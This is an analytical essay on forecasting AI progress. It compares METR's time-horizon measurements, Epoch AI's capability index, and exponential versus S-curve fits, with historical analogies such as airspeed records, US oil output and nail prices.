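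The correction matters mostly for models of the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the study does not explain away the growth of 2025 and 2026. But it does weaken confidence in forecasts of further growth, because difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line beyond 30 hours, where the tasks ran out. Even if the underlying pace of progress stays the same, measured horizons will jump from a week to a month if difficulty levels off again over that range, and will seem to stall if it rises steeply.

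In other fields, the link between human time and difficulty can be weak. METR found a low correlation between the two on video-understanding tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) computes time horizons for a collection of mathematical programming problems. It treats these horizons as summaries of one benchmark that depend on the family of tasks and the human baseline, including which people were timed.

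### When the hard tasks run out

Any suite of timed tasks has a longest task. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original calculation took people eight hours or less. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on May 8, 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing suite.

Estimating the task length at which a model succeeds half the time requires tasks both shorter and longer than that length. The longest tasks take about 30 hours, which is less than one doubling above 16 hours, and few tasks fall in that range. By the six-point rule, a doubling corresponds to about 14 of the 228 tasks, so a few lucky runs or broken tasks can change the estimate a lot at the top of the range. The very wide interval around the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was an early sign of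 this problem. Cotra attributed it to the benchmark being nearly saturated, and added that the human times for many of the long tasks were guessed rather than measured.

Near saturation, large differences in ability change a percentage score by only a point or two. Converting scores into time horizons turns these small differences, including any due to chance, into large differences in hours. A forecaster could therefore see a plateau in a chart of scores and explosive growth in a chart of horizons, even though both cover the same models and tasks.

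To fix this, METR added much longer tasks, which produced November's working-week estimates. This is expensive, because four attempts at a 40-hour task take up to 160 hours of a professional's time and yield a single data point. The May and November readings also come from different sets of tasks, so a change in the tasks can look like a change in AI capabilities. The title of Kinniment and colleagues' November update describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

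### What an ECI point means

The ECI gets around the problem of running out of hard tasks by chaining tests together. Written out, the logistic function that Epoch AI uses for each benchmark is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

where $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch AI searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

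Suppose two benchmarks both have $a = 1$. On the easier one, model X scores 27% and model Y scores 88%, which puts Y three units above X. On the harder one, Y scores 27% and a newer model Z scores 50%, which puts Z one unit above Y. So Z is four units above X, although the two never took the same test. New benchmarks can keep extending the scale upwards as long as people write harder ones and enough models take both the old and the new.

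The size of a unit is arbitrary. Lewis notes that GPT-5 scored 2.7 in an early version of the index and 150 after Epoch AI changed the scale. The zero is arbitrary too, so a model with 160 points is not "twice as good" as one with 80. The spacing between models depends on the assumed logistic formula, and Lewis argues that other formulas would fit the benchmarks just as well. Using a different formula would change the gaps between neighbouring models more than the broad trend.

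A larger worry is that the index may not measure a fixed mixture of skills. It combines results from about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most models have been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks. Benchmark designers also choose tests that separate the current leading models. If developers and new benchmarks both concentrate on mathematics and coding, the index will rise faster than one based on a fixed mixture of skills. This affects how to interpret the acceleration that Epoch AI dates to 2024.

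Nguyen and Fithian describe the difference between the two scales as a trade-off. The time horizon measures AI ability in human working time, but it can only use tasks that somebody has timed. The ECI can combine almost any benchmarks, but its points have no real-world meaning. To say how much work an ECI gain represents, a forecaster has to convert points into hours, at roughly five points per doubling of the time horizon.

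### Benchmark hours and working hours

Naam used such a conversion to calculate that 80% horizons on benchmarks were 33 times as long as on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. Naam derived the benchmark horizons by converting the models' ECI scores into METR hours rather than from direct METR measurements, so an error of five ECI points would double or halve them. Naam also compares the companies' real-work horizons with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best model of September 1, 2026, which gives ratios of 133 and 177. These ratios imply real-work horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

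OpenAI's own data point the same way. On November 18, the company published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on how coding agents perform in its research. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only about a quarter of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. The 46% implies a 50% horizon of roughly two hours, compared with a working week on METR's new suite. That ratio of about 20 is still very large, but smaller than Naam's headline ratio of 33. The figure of 33 is Naam's own calculation, and the ratio for Google rests on Naam's reading of the Gemini 4 Argon model card.

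Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report with the same main title, described a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both descriptions can be true, because a system may complete some well-defined tasks of that length and still fail more than a fifth of the time on everyday requests that would take a colleague 15 minutes.

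Part of the gap comes from whose working time is measured. METR times outsiders who have never seen the project. According to Lewis, METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as such outsiders on tasks from METR's code. If OpenAI measures task length by its own researchers' time, a 12-minute task there might be a two-hour task on METR's scale. Correcting for this difference alone would reduce a ratio of 33 to about three. However, the tenfold figure comes from one organisation's code and may not apply elsewhere.

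Naam lists three objections from critics: that the ECI may be the wrong basis for the comparison, that Anthropic may be well ahead of the other two companies, and that some real tasks are impossible. Outsiders cannot settle the second objection because Anthropic has not published comparable data. The third is stronger than it may seem. *METR Time Horizons* mentions that METR removed flawed tasks from its suite in the 2026 update, but nobody does this for researchers' everyday requests. If 15% of those requests cannot succeed, an agent needs a 94% success rate on the rest to reach 80% overall. With $\beta = 0.7$, that makes the 80% horizon about a quarter as long. If more than 20% cannot succeed, no agent can have an 80% horizon. METR declines to publish 99% horizons partly because broken tasks would distort them.

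Naam found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. Impossible tasks and insiders' greater speed would not explain this if both stayed constant, because they would shorten every horizon by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. The slower growth could mean that benchmark gains only partly carry over to real work. It could also come from the choice of tasks, because OpenAI's researchers gave their agents increasingly complex work during the year, and a two-hour request in October may have been harder than one in June.

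## Exponential and S-shaped fits to the AI record

Forecasters' most direct argument about a ceiling on AI progress has been over METR's time horizon metric. METR fitted an exponential to it in March 2025. In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted a logistic curve to nearly the same data and concluded that growth had already passed its inflection point. The two groups disagreed largely because they measured errors on different scales, and later measurements have tested both curves.

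### METR's exponential

After estimating each model's 50% horizon $h$, METR plotted its logarithm against the model's release date $d$ and fitted a straight line:

$$\ln h = \beta_0 + \beta_1 d$$

A straight line fitted to the logarithm of the time horizon is an exponential in hours, with a doubling time of $0.69/\beta_1$. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* estimated a doubling time of about seven months for models released since 2019. The best model at the time had a horizon of about an hour, so a working month of 167 hours was a little over seven doublings away. METR therefore projected that AI systems could automate many month-long software tasks within five years.

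The line accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithms, but this close fit is weak evidence about the shape of recent growth. Six years at seven months per doubling is about ten doublings, and a curve can fit most of them well while being far off on the last one or two.

METR also tried a straight line in hours and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date, but the exponential fitted much better than either. METR rejects a logistic curve because it has seen no evidence of growth slowing, and because the early part of a logistic looks exponential, so small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes" (ceilings).

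The first reason is weaker than it looks, because a quantity at a tenth of its ceiling on a logistic curve has lost only a tenth of its growth rate. METR could hardly have detected such a small change in its 2025 data. METR noted that the doubling time might have dropped to three to five months in 2024, but only six data points supported that estimate, according to *METR Time Horizons*. The second reason is sound, but it applies to any fitted ceiling and does not make a nearby one less likely.

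### A logistic fit to the same record

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) is the source of the logistic fit. It fits the curve to METR's time horizons, rather than their logarithms, for 15 models that had been state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. The curve's inflection point is June 6, 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. Its mean squared error is 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. These figures must be in squared minutes, because in hours the exponential's typical error would be 18 hours, longer than any horizon in the data. The typical error is therefore about 5 minutes for the logistic and 18 minutes for the exponential.

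An inflection point in the past implies a low ceiling, because a logistic curve has at most one doubling left after its inflection point. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's readings from around the inflection date: 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. A curve running between them with its inflection point on June 6 would be at about 1 hour 43 minutes on that date, so its ceiling would be twice that, or just under three and a half hours.

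Ge and colleagues say they aim to show how fragile existing forecasts are, not to make one of their own, and they call continued exponential improvement plausible. A later version, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Its title is more definite than the earlier one, but in the abstract they still say they are not offering a rigorous forecast and call for better ways to evaluate other people's forecasts.

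### Errors in minutes and errors in doublings

A curve fitted by minimising squared errors in minutes will follow the newest models closely and be little affected by the rest, because the same percentage error counts for far more on a longer horizon. Missing a five-minute horizon by 10% gives a squared error of 0.25, while missing GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes by 10% gives 188, about 750 times as much. A fit to logarithms gives both misses equal weight.

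Only five of the 15 models, those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet onwards, had horizons of about an hour or more, so these five largely determined a curve with three parameters. Ge and colleagues observe that recent progress lies on the nearly straight middle stretch of their curve. But the horizon grew by only 1.2 doublings between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (59 minutes) and GPT-5 (137 minutes), and a straight line and an exponential are hard to tell apart over such a short range. Halfway between the two models in time, the line would be at 98 minutes and the exponential at 90, and METR's measurements are not precise enough to separate those numbers.

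Least squares works best when the errors are about the same size at every point. Errors in time horizons grow with the horizon, as the very wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 shows, so logarithms suit the data better, although there is a case for giving recent models more weight because GPT-2 is a poor guide to what happens after GPT-5. The exponential's larger error in minutes is also weaker evidence against it than it seems, because squaring magnifies the biggest misses. Missing just one of the 15 models by 71 minutes would be enough to produce a mean squared error of 340.

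### The two-part curve

Ge and colleagues' second model has a more interesting explanation behind it. They suppose that the older route to better models, more data and larger size, became too expensive and ran into diminishing returns, and that reasoning then kept progress going. In their formula the two contributions multiply:

$$h = \gamma_1\,b(d)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2\,r(d)\bigr)$$

Here $b$ is the ability of the base model, $r$ is the contribution of reasoning (zero for models without it), and each follows its own logistic curve. They prove that a product of S-curves can look exponential for a long time before it levels off. Fitted to METR's data, the base curve has its inflection point on November 21, 2024, and the reasoning curve on June 6, 2026. The model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 3, 2026, and then flattens.

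The data provide very little evidence for either inflection date. All the 2025 models on the list can reason, so there is no direct evidence of how base models developed after their supposed inflection point in November 2024. The formula has to divide each later model's ability between the base and reasoning parts. The reasoning curve's inflection point is more than six months after the release of the newest model in the data.

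The paper reports a mean squared error of 204 for this model and 2,875 for a version with exponentials in place of the two S-curves, and treats the gap as support for S-shaped growth. But the exponential version becomes METR's curve when $\gamma_2$ is zero, so if both had been fitted to minimise the same error, it could not do worse than METR's 340. Its error is more than eight times that. The two-part S-curve also contains the plain logistic as a special case, yet its error is more than seven times the plain logistic's. This happens because Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part versions to successes and failures on individual tasks and only afterwards scored them in minutes, so the errors reflect the fitting method as well as the shape of the curve.

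Ge and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say that the comparison across methods is unfair, that their statistical models have more parameters than METR's, and that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it. They propose choosing between the curves by how well each predicts later AI models.

### What METR measured next

On December 19, 2025, before the paper came out, METR published a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which was above the plain logistic's ceiling. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives the same figure. The newest model in Ge and colleagues' data dates from a month before that reading. On February 20, 2026, eleven days after the date on the preprint, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. Even the low end of its interval, 5.3 hours, was above the logistic's ceiling.

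The table compares three later measurements with a projection that starts from GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 and doubles every seven months, the rate METR originally estimated. It also compares them with the ceiling implied by the plain logistic curve.

| METR's reading | Measured horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Logistic ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025 | 4.8 hours | 3.5 hours | 3.4 hours |
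| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 12 hours | 4.3 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Best models, November 2026 | about 40 hours | 10.6 hours | 3.4 hours |

For Claude Opus 4.5, both curves are about half a doubling too low. By November, the exponential is almost two doublings too low and the logistic at least three and a half. Ge and colleagues were therefore right that a single exponential with a fixed doubling time does not describe the record, but the record rose faster than the exponential predicted.

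Part of the jump to November could come from the longer tasks in the new suite that Kinniment and colleagues used. But the November horizon would still exceed the logistic's ceiling unless the new suite overstated horizons more than tenfold, and the February horizon, measured on the older suite, had already exceeded it. From GPT-5 to November 2026, the horizon doubled about every 3.8 months, close to the 3.6 months METR reports.

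The growth rate gives a second test, which does not depend on where the ceiling is. On any logistic curve, relative growth falls from the start, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. In August 2025, two months after the supposed inflection point, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The figure reported in November 2026 is about 110 days. Each yearly estimate depends on a handful of models, but the doubling times get steadily shorter, which is the opposite of what a logistic curve requires.

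There is less evidence from outside METR's suite. *WeirdML Time Horizons* reports that a single curve fits the horizons on the WeirdML benchmark very well from June 2023 to February 2026. A plateau that began in mid-2025 should have made that fit poor. But a language model estimated the human working times on WeirdML, so its horizons are less trustworthy than METR's.

The two-part curve lasted longer, because it allowed rapid growth until the middle of 2026. After early July, both of its parts are past their inflection points, so each can grow less than twofold and the horizon less than fourfold. A seven-month doubling from GPT-5 gives a horizon of just under 7 hours in early July, which puts the ceiling below about 27 hours. A working week is well above that, but the margin is not large given how rough the calculation is and that METR had changed its tasks. Ge and colleagues also made an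 exception for new breakthroughs on the scale of reasoning, and a defender could argue that one arrived in 2026. Unless forecasters agree in advance on what would count as a breakthrough, no measured horizon could refute the model.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts the paper first in a list of premature forecasts of a levelling-off, ahead of repeated predictions that the growth of solar power was about to stall. The essay calls the fitted curve a prediction, which is harsher than the paper's own description. But the paper did claim, based on that fit, that the inflection point had already passed, and the later readings show that this was wrong.

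### Four curves that fit equally well

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalysed METR's measurements and found that several shapes, including one with a ceiling, fit them equally well, so the failure of one S-curve does not show that the exponential is right. The reanalysis mainly used data from a revision in which METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals.

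The reanalysis borrows a method from educational testing that uses exam results to estimate each student's ability, each question's difficulty, and how sharply each question separates strong students from weak ones. Here the AI models are the students and METR's tasks are the questions. A task's difficulty depends on the logarithm of the human working time plus a random term that METR's own method doesn't include, so two tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty.

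The author then tried four formulas for how ability changes with release date. Because ability is on a logarithmic scale, a straight line means exponential growth in hours. A quadratic grows faster than that. A power law can grow faster or slower than an exponential, and the faster kind fit the data better. The fourth formula is an S-curve with a ceiling on ability. All four predicted held-out results almost equally well, and their scores differed by at most about six points on the usual statistical measure. This test measures how well a formula fills gaps in the existing record, so it cannot show which one will predict next year's models.

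The formulas give very different dates for longer horizons. The table shows the mean dates at which each formula reaches a 50% horizon of one month and of 125 years, with 95% intervals. The author associates the 125-year threshold with an automated coder in forecasts by the AI Futures Project.

| Ability over time | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028–May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031–Oct 2033) |
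| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027–Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028–Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027–Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028–Mar 2032) |
| S-curve with ceiling | almost never | almost never |

The straight-line and quadratic fits give 125-year dates two and a half years apart, and the S-curve gives no such date. The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. The estimated date barely moved from the value assumed at the outset, so the data contained almost no information about it.

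The straight line implies a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1. Counting back from September 2028 at that rate suggests that "one month" means a calendar month of roughly 720 hours, because a working month of 167 hours would put the horizon at only about 50 minutes at the end of 2025, when METR had already measured almost five hours. A horizon of one working week in November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months, would reach 720 hours around February 2028, close to the power law's mean date and about a month before the straight line's interval begins. This slightly favours the faster curves, but an error of one doubling in November's reading would shift the date by 3.6 months.

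The S-curve in this reanalysis has not been contradicted by later data, as the one in Ge and colleagues' paper was. It almost never reaches one month, but one month is more than four doublings above a working week. A ceiling anywhere between the two would be consistent with the November measurement.

One commenter objected that the steeper curves would probably fit the years before 2024 badly, and that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit best over the full period since 2019. The author refitted all four formulas to the combined data, and their scores then differed by at most about three points. The older models added a visible kink to the record, which none of the smooth curves fit well. The kink may reflect a switch from a slower exponential to a faster one, as *METR Time Horizons* describes, but the reanalysis did not test a curve with a break.

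### How far the human times can be trusted

The intervals in that table are too narrow, as the author acknowledges, because the calculation treats the human working times as exact. Those times are least certain for the longest tasks. A statistician who does some work with METR wrote in the discussion that only about five of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who had completed them, and that the rest were estimates. The statistician also recalled hearing that, for some tasks with both an estimate and a measured time, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

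How these doubtful lengths are handled makes a large difference at 80% reliability. The reanalysis put the newest model's 80% horizon at around 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but at only about 5 minutes for a task picked at random, because the hardest tasks pull the success rate down. METR's own figure was 42 minutes. The statistician agreed that the random task was the right one to use, but had built a similar model that gave results about twice METR's. The statistician's best guess was that the reanalysis had counted errors in estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. Switching from the average task to the random one delays the forecast date for a one-month horizon at 80% reliability by 11 to 20 months, depending on the curve.

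In November 2026, ErnestScribbler estimated how uncertainty in human completion times affects the trend in AI time horizons. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although the horizons could shift by more than a factor of two and their confidence intervals widened by 14%. Errors in the human times therefore cannot easily explain why no slowdown appeared. The only bias the analysis could not test was that METR might have assigned stronger professionals to harder tasks. They would finish sooner than typical experts, so the longest tasks would look shorter than they should and METR would have underestimated the growth in horizons. Correcting this bias would make a plateau in 2025 even less likely.

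If growth is logistic, a fairly reliable doubling time also gives a rough lower bound on headroom. A forecaster who can measure the recent growth rate to within about a sixth, roughly the precision of the 4.3-month estimate, could detect a slowdown once the horizon passed about a sixth of its ceiling. If no slowdown is detectable at a 40-hour horizon, the ceiling is about 240 hours or more, which is at least two and a half doublings away. The bound fails if something else sped up growth at the same time and hid the slowdown, or if the slowdown starts late and abruptly.

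### Work that cannot be checked automatically

Almost all the measurements in this dispute come from tasks that a program can score. METR (2026) reported in June that AI agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify, as in finding security holes or making code run faster. The agents were significantly weaker at strategic judgment and at anticipating an adversary's moves. In its November update, METR tested judgment more directly. According to Newsroom America, the models failed to design a useful evaluation and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

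Reinforcement learning is a plausible reason for the difference. It works best when a program can check an answer immediately, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. The three measures on which Epoch AI found that progress had sped up are also concentrated in programming and mathematics, and Epoch warns that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to verify. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a related METR finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. That finding also relies largely on the ECI.

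A low score can still be rising quickly, so weak results on judgment in 2026 are not evidence of a plateau. Software horizons grew from about an hour in early 2025 to a working week less than two years later. To find out whether judgment is improving in a similar way, METR would have to give comparable tasks to several successive generations of models. Until it does, forecasters have no trend in judgment to fit with an exponential or an S-curve.

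## How successor technologies move the ceiling

Most fields contain several technologies, and a field's record can keep rising after each one stops improving, as long as a better one takes over in time. A long exponential may therefore be a chain of short S-curves, in which case its headroom depends partly on technologies that nobody has invented yet. Fitting one curve to AI's record ignores this possibility by treating AI as a single technology with at most one ceiling.

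### Records that outlast their technologies

The airspeed record is a standard example. In April 1939 the piston-engined Messerschmitt Me 209 reached 755 km/h, not far below the practical limit for propellers, which lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound. Jets took the record in 1945, and by July 1976 the Lockheed SR-71 had raised it to about 3,530 km/h. An S-curve fitted to propeller aircraft could have estimated their limit correctly and still been too low by more than a factor of four for aircraft in general.

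No jet has beaten the SR-71's speed record in the fifty years since it was set. Astral Codex Ten counts three or four generations of engine in the record's history and argues that the last one reached its limit when there was no economic or regulatory will to develop another. The rocket-powered X-15 had already shown that faster flight was physically possible, reaching over 7,200 km/h in 1967, although a bomber had to carry it aloft first and its flights don't count towards the jet record.

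A successor technology raised the ceiling on American oil production decades after output had peaked. Hubbert modeled cumulative oil extraction as an S-curve, so he expected annual output, which is the slope of that curve, to peak at the inflection point. Output did peak in 1970, about when he had predicted, at about 9.6 million barrels a day, and by 2008 it had fallen to about 5 million. Drillers then combined horizontal wells with hydraulic fracturing to release oil from shale. Output passed the old peak in 2018, so a forecast that 1970 was the all-time high would have held for 48 years.

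### Tests of the S-curve on single technologies

The picture of stacked S-curves is accurate only if each technology follows one. Clayton Christensen tested this on the history of computer disk drives in *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve* (1992). Components such as the heads that read and write data improved along S-curves, but the curves flattened at different levels for different manufacturers. Some firms switched to a new component early, while others stayed with the old one and got far more performance out of it. Christensen concluded that progress in an established technology may slow because firms expect it to mature and stop working on it. It is similarly unclear whether AI models without reasoning reached a limit, because their scores stopped rising after developers had moved much of their effort elsewhere.

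In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis rejected the idea that a technology's performance follows a single S-curve. They followed 14 technologies in four markets and found that performance tended to stand still for long periods and then jump. Some rival technologies overtook each other more than once, while others never did. In a later summary, they give the example of gas-discharge lamps, which stagnated, lost their lead to arc-discharge lamps, and regained it after almost 20 years. For most of that time, anyone looking at the data would have had good reason to think gas discharge had reached its ceiling.

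Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, compared forecasting models on 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, computer memory, displays and car batteries. For each technology, they recorded the best performance of any product on sale each year. They fitted the models to all but the last five years of each record, then checked the forecasts against those five years. Their own model, Step and Wait, predicts the size of the next jump in performance and when it will come, using the technology's history and the typical pattern of the other technologies.

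The table shows median errors for five of the models, using performance data alone. The errors are in natural logarithms, and the last column converts them into factors.

| Model | Assumed path | Median error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step and Wait | irregular jumps | 0.20 | 1.22 times |
| No change | flat | 0.24 | 1.27 times |
| Logistic | S-curve | 0.27 | 1.31 times |
| Gompertz | S-curve | 0.31 | 1.36 times |
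| Exponential | constant growth rate | 0.45 | 1.57 times |

Repeating the last known value predicted better than every smooth curve, and the exponential did worst. When Sood and colleagues added facts such as a technology's year of introduction and its number of rivals, the error of Step and Wait fell to 0.13, while the logistic's rose to 0.31.

These results are a good reason to distrust smooth curves for a single technology over five years, but they apply poorly to AI. Forecasting no change works well when steps are rare. Step and Wait reports an average wait between steps of almost 20 years for incandescent bulbs and 15 months for magnetic storage, whereas AI companies release new models every few months. A forecast of no change from GPT-5's time horizon in August 2025 would have been about four doublings too low by November 2026. The contest also scored each technology separately, but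 a record that combines several technologies can be much smoother than any of them if they jump at different times.

### A product of logistic curves

Ge and colleagues give a mathematical version of this in the theorem behind their two-part curve. They take $k$ components, each following a logistic curve $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$ with a ceiling of 1. The inflection points are evenly spaced at times $\alpha, 2\alpha, \ldots, k\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is at least 2. Overall ability is the product:

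$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \sigma(x - i\alpha)$$

The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, and each logistic factor here grows at a relative rate of $1 - \sigma$. The overall rate is therefore

$$\frac{f'(x)}{f(x)} = k - \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma(x - i\alpha)$$

Before the first inflection point, every $\sigma$ is small, so the rate is close to $k$ and ability grows like $e^{kx}$. As each component passes its inflection point, its contribution to the rate drops from about 1 to about 0, so the overall rate falls to about $k - 1$, then $k - 2$, and so on, or roughly $k - x/\alpha$. By the theorem, ability is at least a quarter of its ceiling from the last inflection point onwards, so at most two doublings remain.

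Suppose there are four components and ability at first doubles every six months. The doubling time rises to about eight months once the first component has levelled off, to a year once the second has, and to two years once the third has. Growth stops after the fourth levels off. Ge and colleagues describe progress as continuing exponentially, with a shrinking base, until the final inflection point. On a logarithmic chart, however, this curve bends downwards from the beginning instead of running straight, slightly at first and then obviously.

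A fixed set of such components cannot sustain steady exponential growth or speed it up, because each term in the sum only reduces the growth rate. For the rate to hold, a new component has to start contributing whenever an old one runs out. METR's doubling time fell from about seven months to 3.6, so if the theorem's assumptions roughly hold, a new component started contributing during that period.

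The theorem unrealistically assumes that all $k$ components are present and growing from the start, as if reasoning had been improving exponentially long before anyone trained a model to reason. Ge and colleagues fitted a two-part curve to METR's data in which reasoning enters as the factor $1 + \gamma_2 r$ instead. This factor stays at about 1 until reasoning matters and then rises, so a component that arrives late can make growth accelerate.

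With components of this second kind, it is easy to work out how much each one must contribute. If one arrives every $T$ months and eventually multiplies ability by $G$, the average doubling time is

$$d = \frac{T}{\log_2 G}$$

To keep the time horizon doubling every 3.6 months, each new component would have to lengthen it about tenfold if one arrived every year, or about a hundredfold if one arrived every two years.

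All this depends on the components multiplying rather than adding. If pretraining and reasoning each improve tenfold, their product rises a hundredfold, but their sum rises only tenfold. In a sum, each new technology must also contribute as much as all the earlier ones combined to double the total. Ge and colleagues argue that the components multiply because reasoning depends on a strong base model and greatly increases what that model can do. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that nobody has properly tested it.

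### AI's components so far

AI developers have added several components since 2019, starting with larger pretraining runs. They then added instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, and the closely related use of human ratings to reward better answers. These two methods turned text predictors into chatbots in 2022. Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning followed in 2024. The most recent addition is agents, which are models that work in a loop with tools such as a code editor, checking results and trying again until they finish the task.

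This sequence resembles a stack of S-curves, but the boundaries between components are hard to identify. Instruction tuning may have added little new ability and mostly made existing ability easier to use. Developers often train reasoning and tool use together, so outsiders can't easily tell how much each contributed to the recent growth in time horizons. Ge and colleagues count only two components, treating instruction tuning as part of the base model, and say that both could be split further into data, training methods and architecture. The number of components, and therefore the date of the "last" inflection point, depends on how finely the forecaster divides the technology.

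Forecasters who expect growth to stop without a breakthrough need a test of what counts as one. For example, a method might count as a breakthrough if models of late 2026 lack it and it lengthens a model's time horizon at least fourfold compared with the same model without it. Forecasters can make this comparison for reasoning because developers can switch it off in some models. Continual learning, in which a model keeps updating itself from the work it does, is a popular candidate for the next breakthrough, and the same comparison would work for it.

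A fourfold increase is a modest requirement, equal to two doublings or about seven months of growth at the pace METR reported in November. If each new component adds no more than that, keeping up the pace would require several new components every two years, or existing ones would have to supply most of the growth.

### Forecasting the next arrival

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates how long the next major advance in AI might take. He is responding to people who think that language models can never become AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever a person can) and that a "new paradigm" must therefore come first. He applies Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared nine years ago,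 so the median wait for an equally important advance is nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years, with a 25% chance of five or less.

The result depends heavily on which past advance sets the standard. Reasoning models appeared about two years ago, so the same rule gives a median wait of only two years for another advance of that size. Ge and colleagues have advances of this size in mind when they say growth needs new breakthroughs. The landmarks on Alexander's list get closer together towards the present (2010, 2017, 2022 and 2024), but recent advances are easier to remember, and a list drawn up in 2040 might leave out one or two of them.

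Researchers usually make a field's easiest discoveries first, which should lengthen the waits between advances. Alexander replies that fields also gain researchers, that the two effects have tended to cancel out, and that AI research is growing unusually fast. Sood and colleagues' data offer mixed support. More recently introduced technologies improved in larger steps with shorter waits, as Alexander would expect. But in markets with more competing technologies, the steps were smaller and the waits longer, possibly because money and talent were spread more thinly. The data did not include research spending, so Sood and colleagues could not directly test the effect of extra researchers.

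Alexander also expects little delay between one technology and the next. If language models stopped improving with scale, he thinks the leading companies would try ideas they already had, and progress would resume after a few months from about where it had stopped. The arrival of reasoning models fits this well, since the first ones started at about the ECI score where the older kind ended. But they were a favourable case, because they were built on top of pretraining and so kept almost all of the older models' abilities.

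According to Brian Potter's *The Origins of Efficiency* (2025), quoted in Arnold Kling's review for Econlib, a new technology often performs much worse than the established one at first, even if its ceiling is far higher, and solving one problem tends to reveal others. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer, thinks the first AGI may use deep learning but not language models. A successor of that kind might need years to catch up. Alexander replies that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into building bigger systems, and that companies now have the computing power ready. That would shorten the delay, except where it comes from problems that more computing power can't solve.

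Successors can also stop coming. American Affairs' *The Long March of Process*, another review of Potter's book, describes industrial progress as a series of stacked S-curves, but repeats Potter's warning that there isn't always a successor. A Hacker News commenter cites nails as an example from the same book. Successive innovations cut their cost by over 90%, until the innovations ran out in the middle of the 20th century.

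*The Price of Nails since 1695* (Sichel, 2021) shows that the price of a nail, relative to other consumer prices, fell about tenfold between the late 1700s and the middle of the 20th century. Blacksmiths forged nails by hand, at about one a minute, until machines that cut them from iron strips took over in the early 19th century. Steel wire nails followed in the late 1880s. The price fell fastest from the early 1820s to 1860 and from the early 1880s to about 1930, and it hardly moved in the two decades between. A forecaster in 1880 could easily have concluded that the price had reached its final plateau, but it was about to fall rapidly for another half-century.

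The real price of nails rose after the 1930s, but this plateau is less clear-cut than the commenter suggests. Sichel attributes part of the rise to more expensive materials. Another part probably comes from a change in which nails the figures cover, because American producers moved to specialised nails when imports took over the market for basic ones. The tools for driving nails also improved. Sichel estimates that a nail gun cuts the cost of an installed nail, including labour, from 7.7 cents to 3.6, which more than doubles efficiency but doesn't appear in a chart of nail prices.

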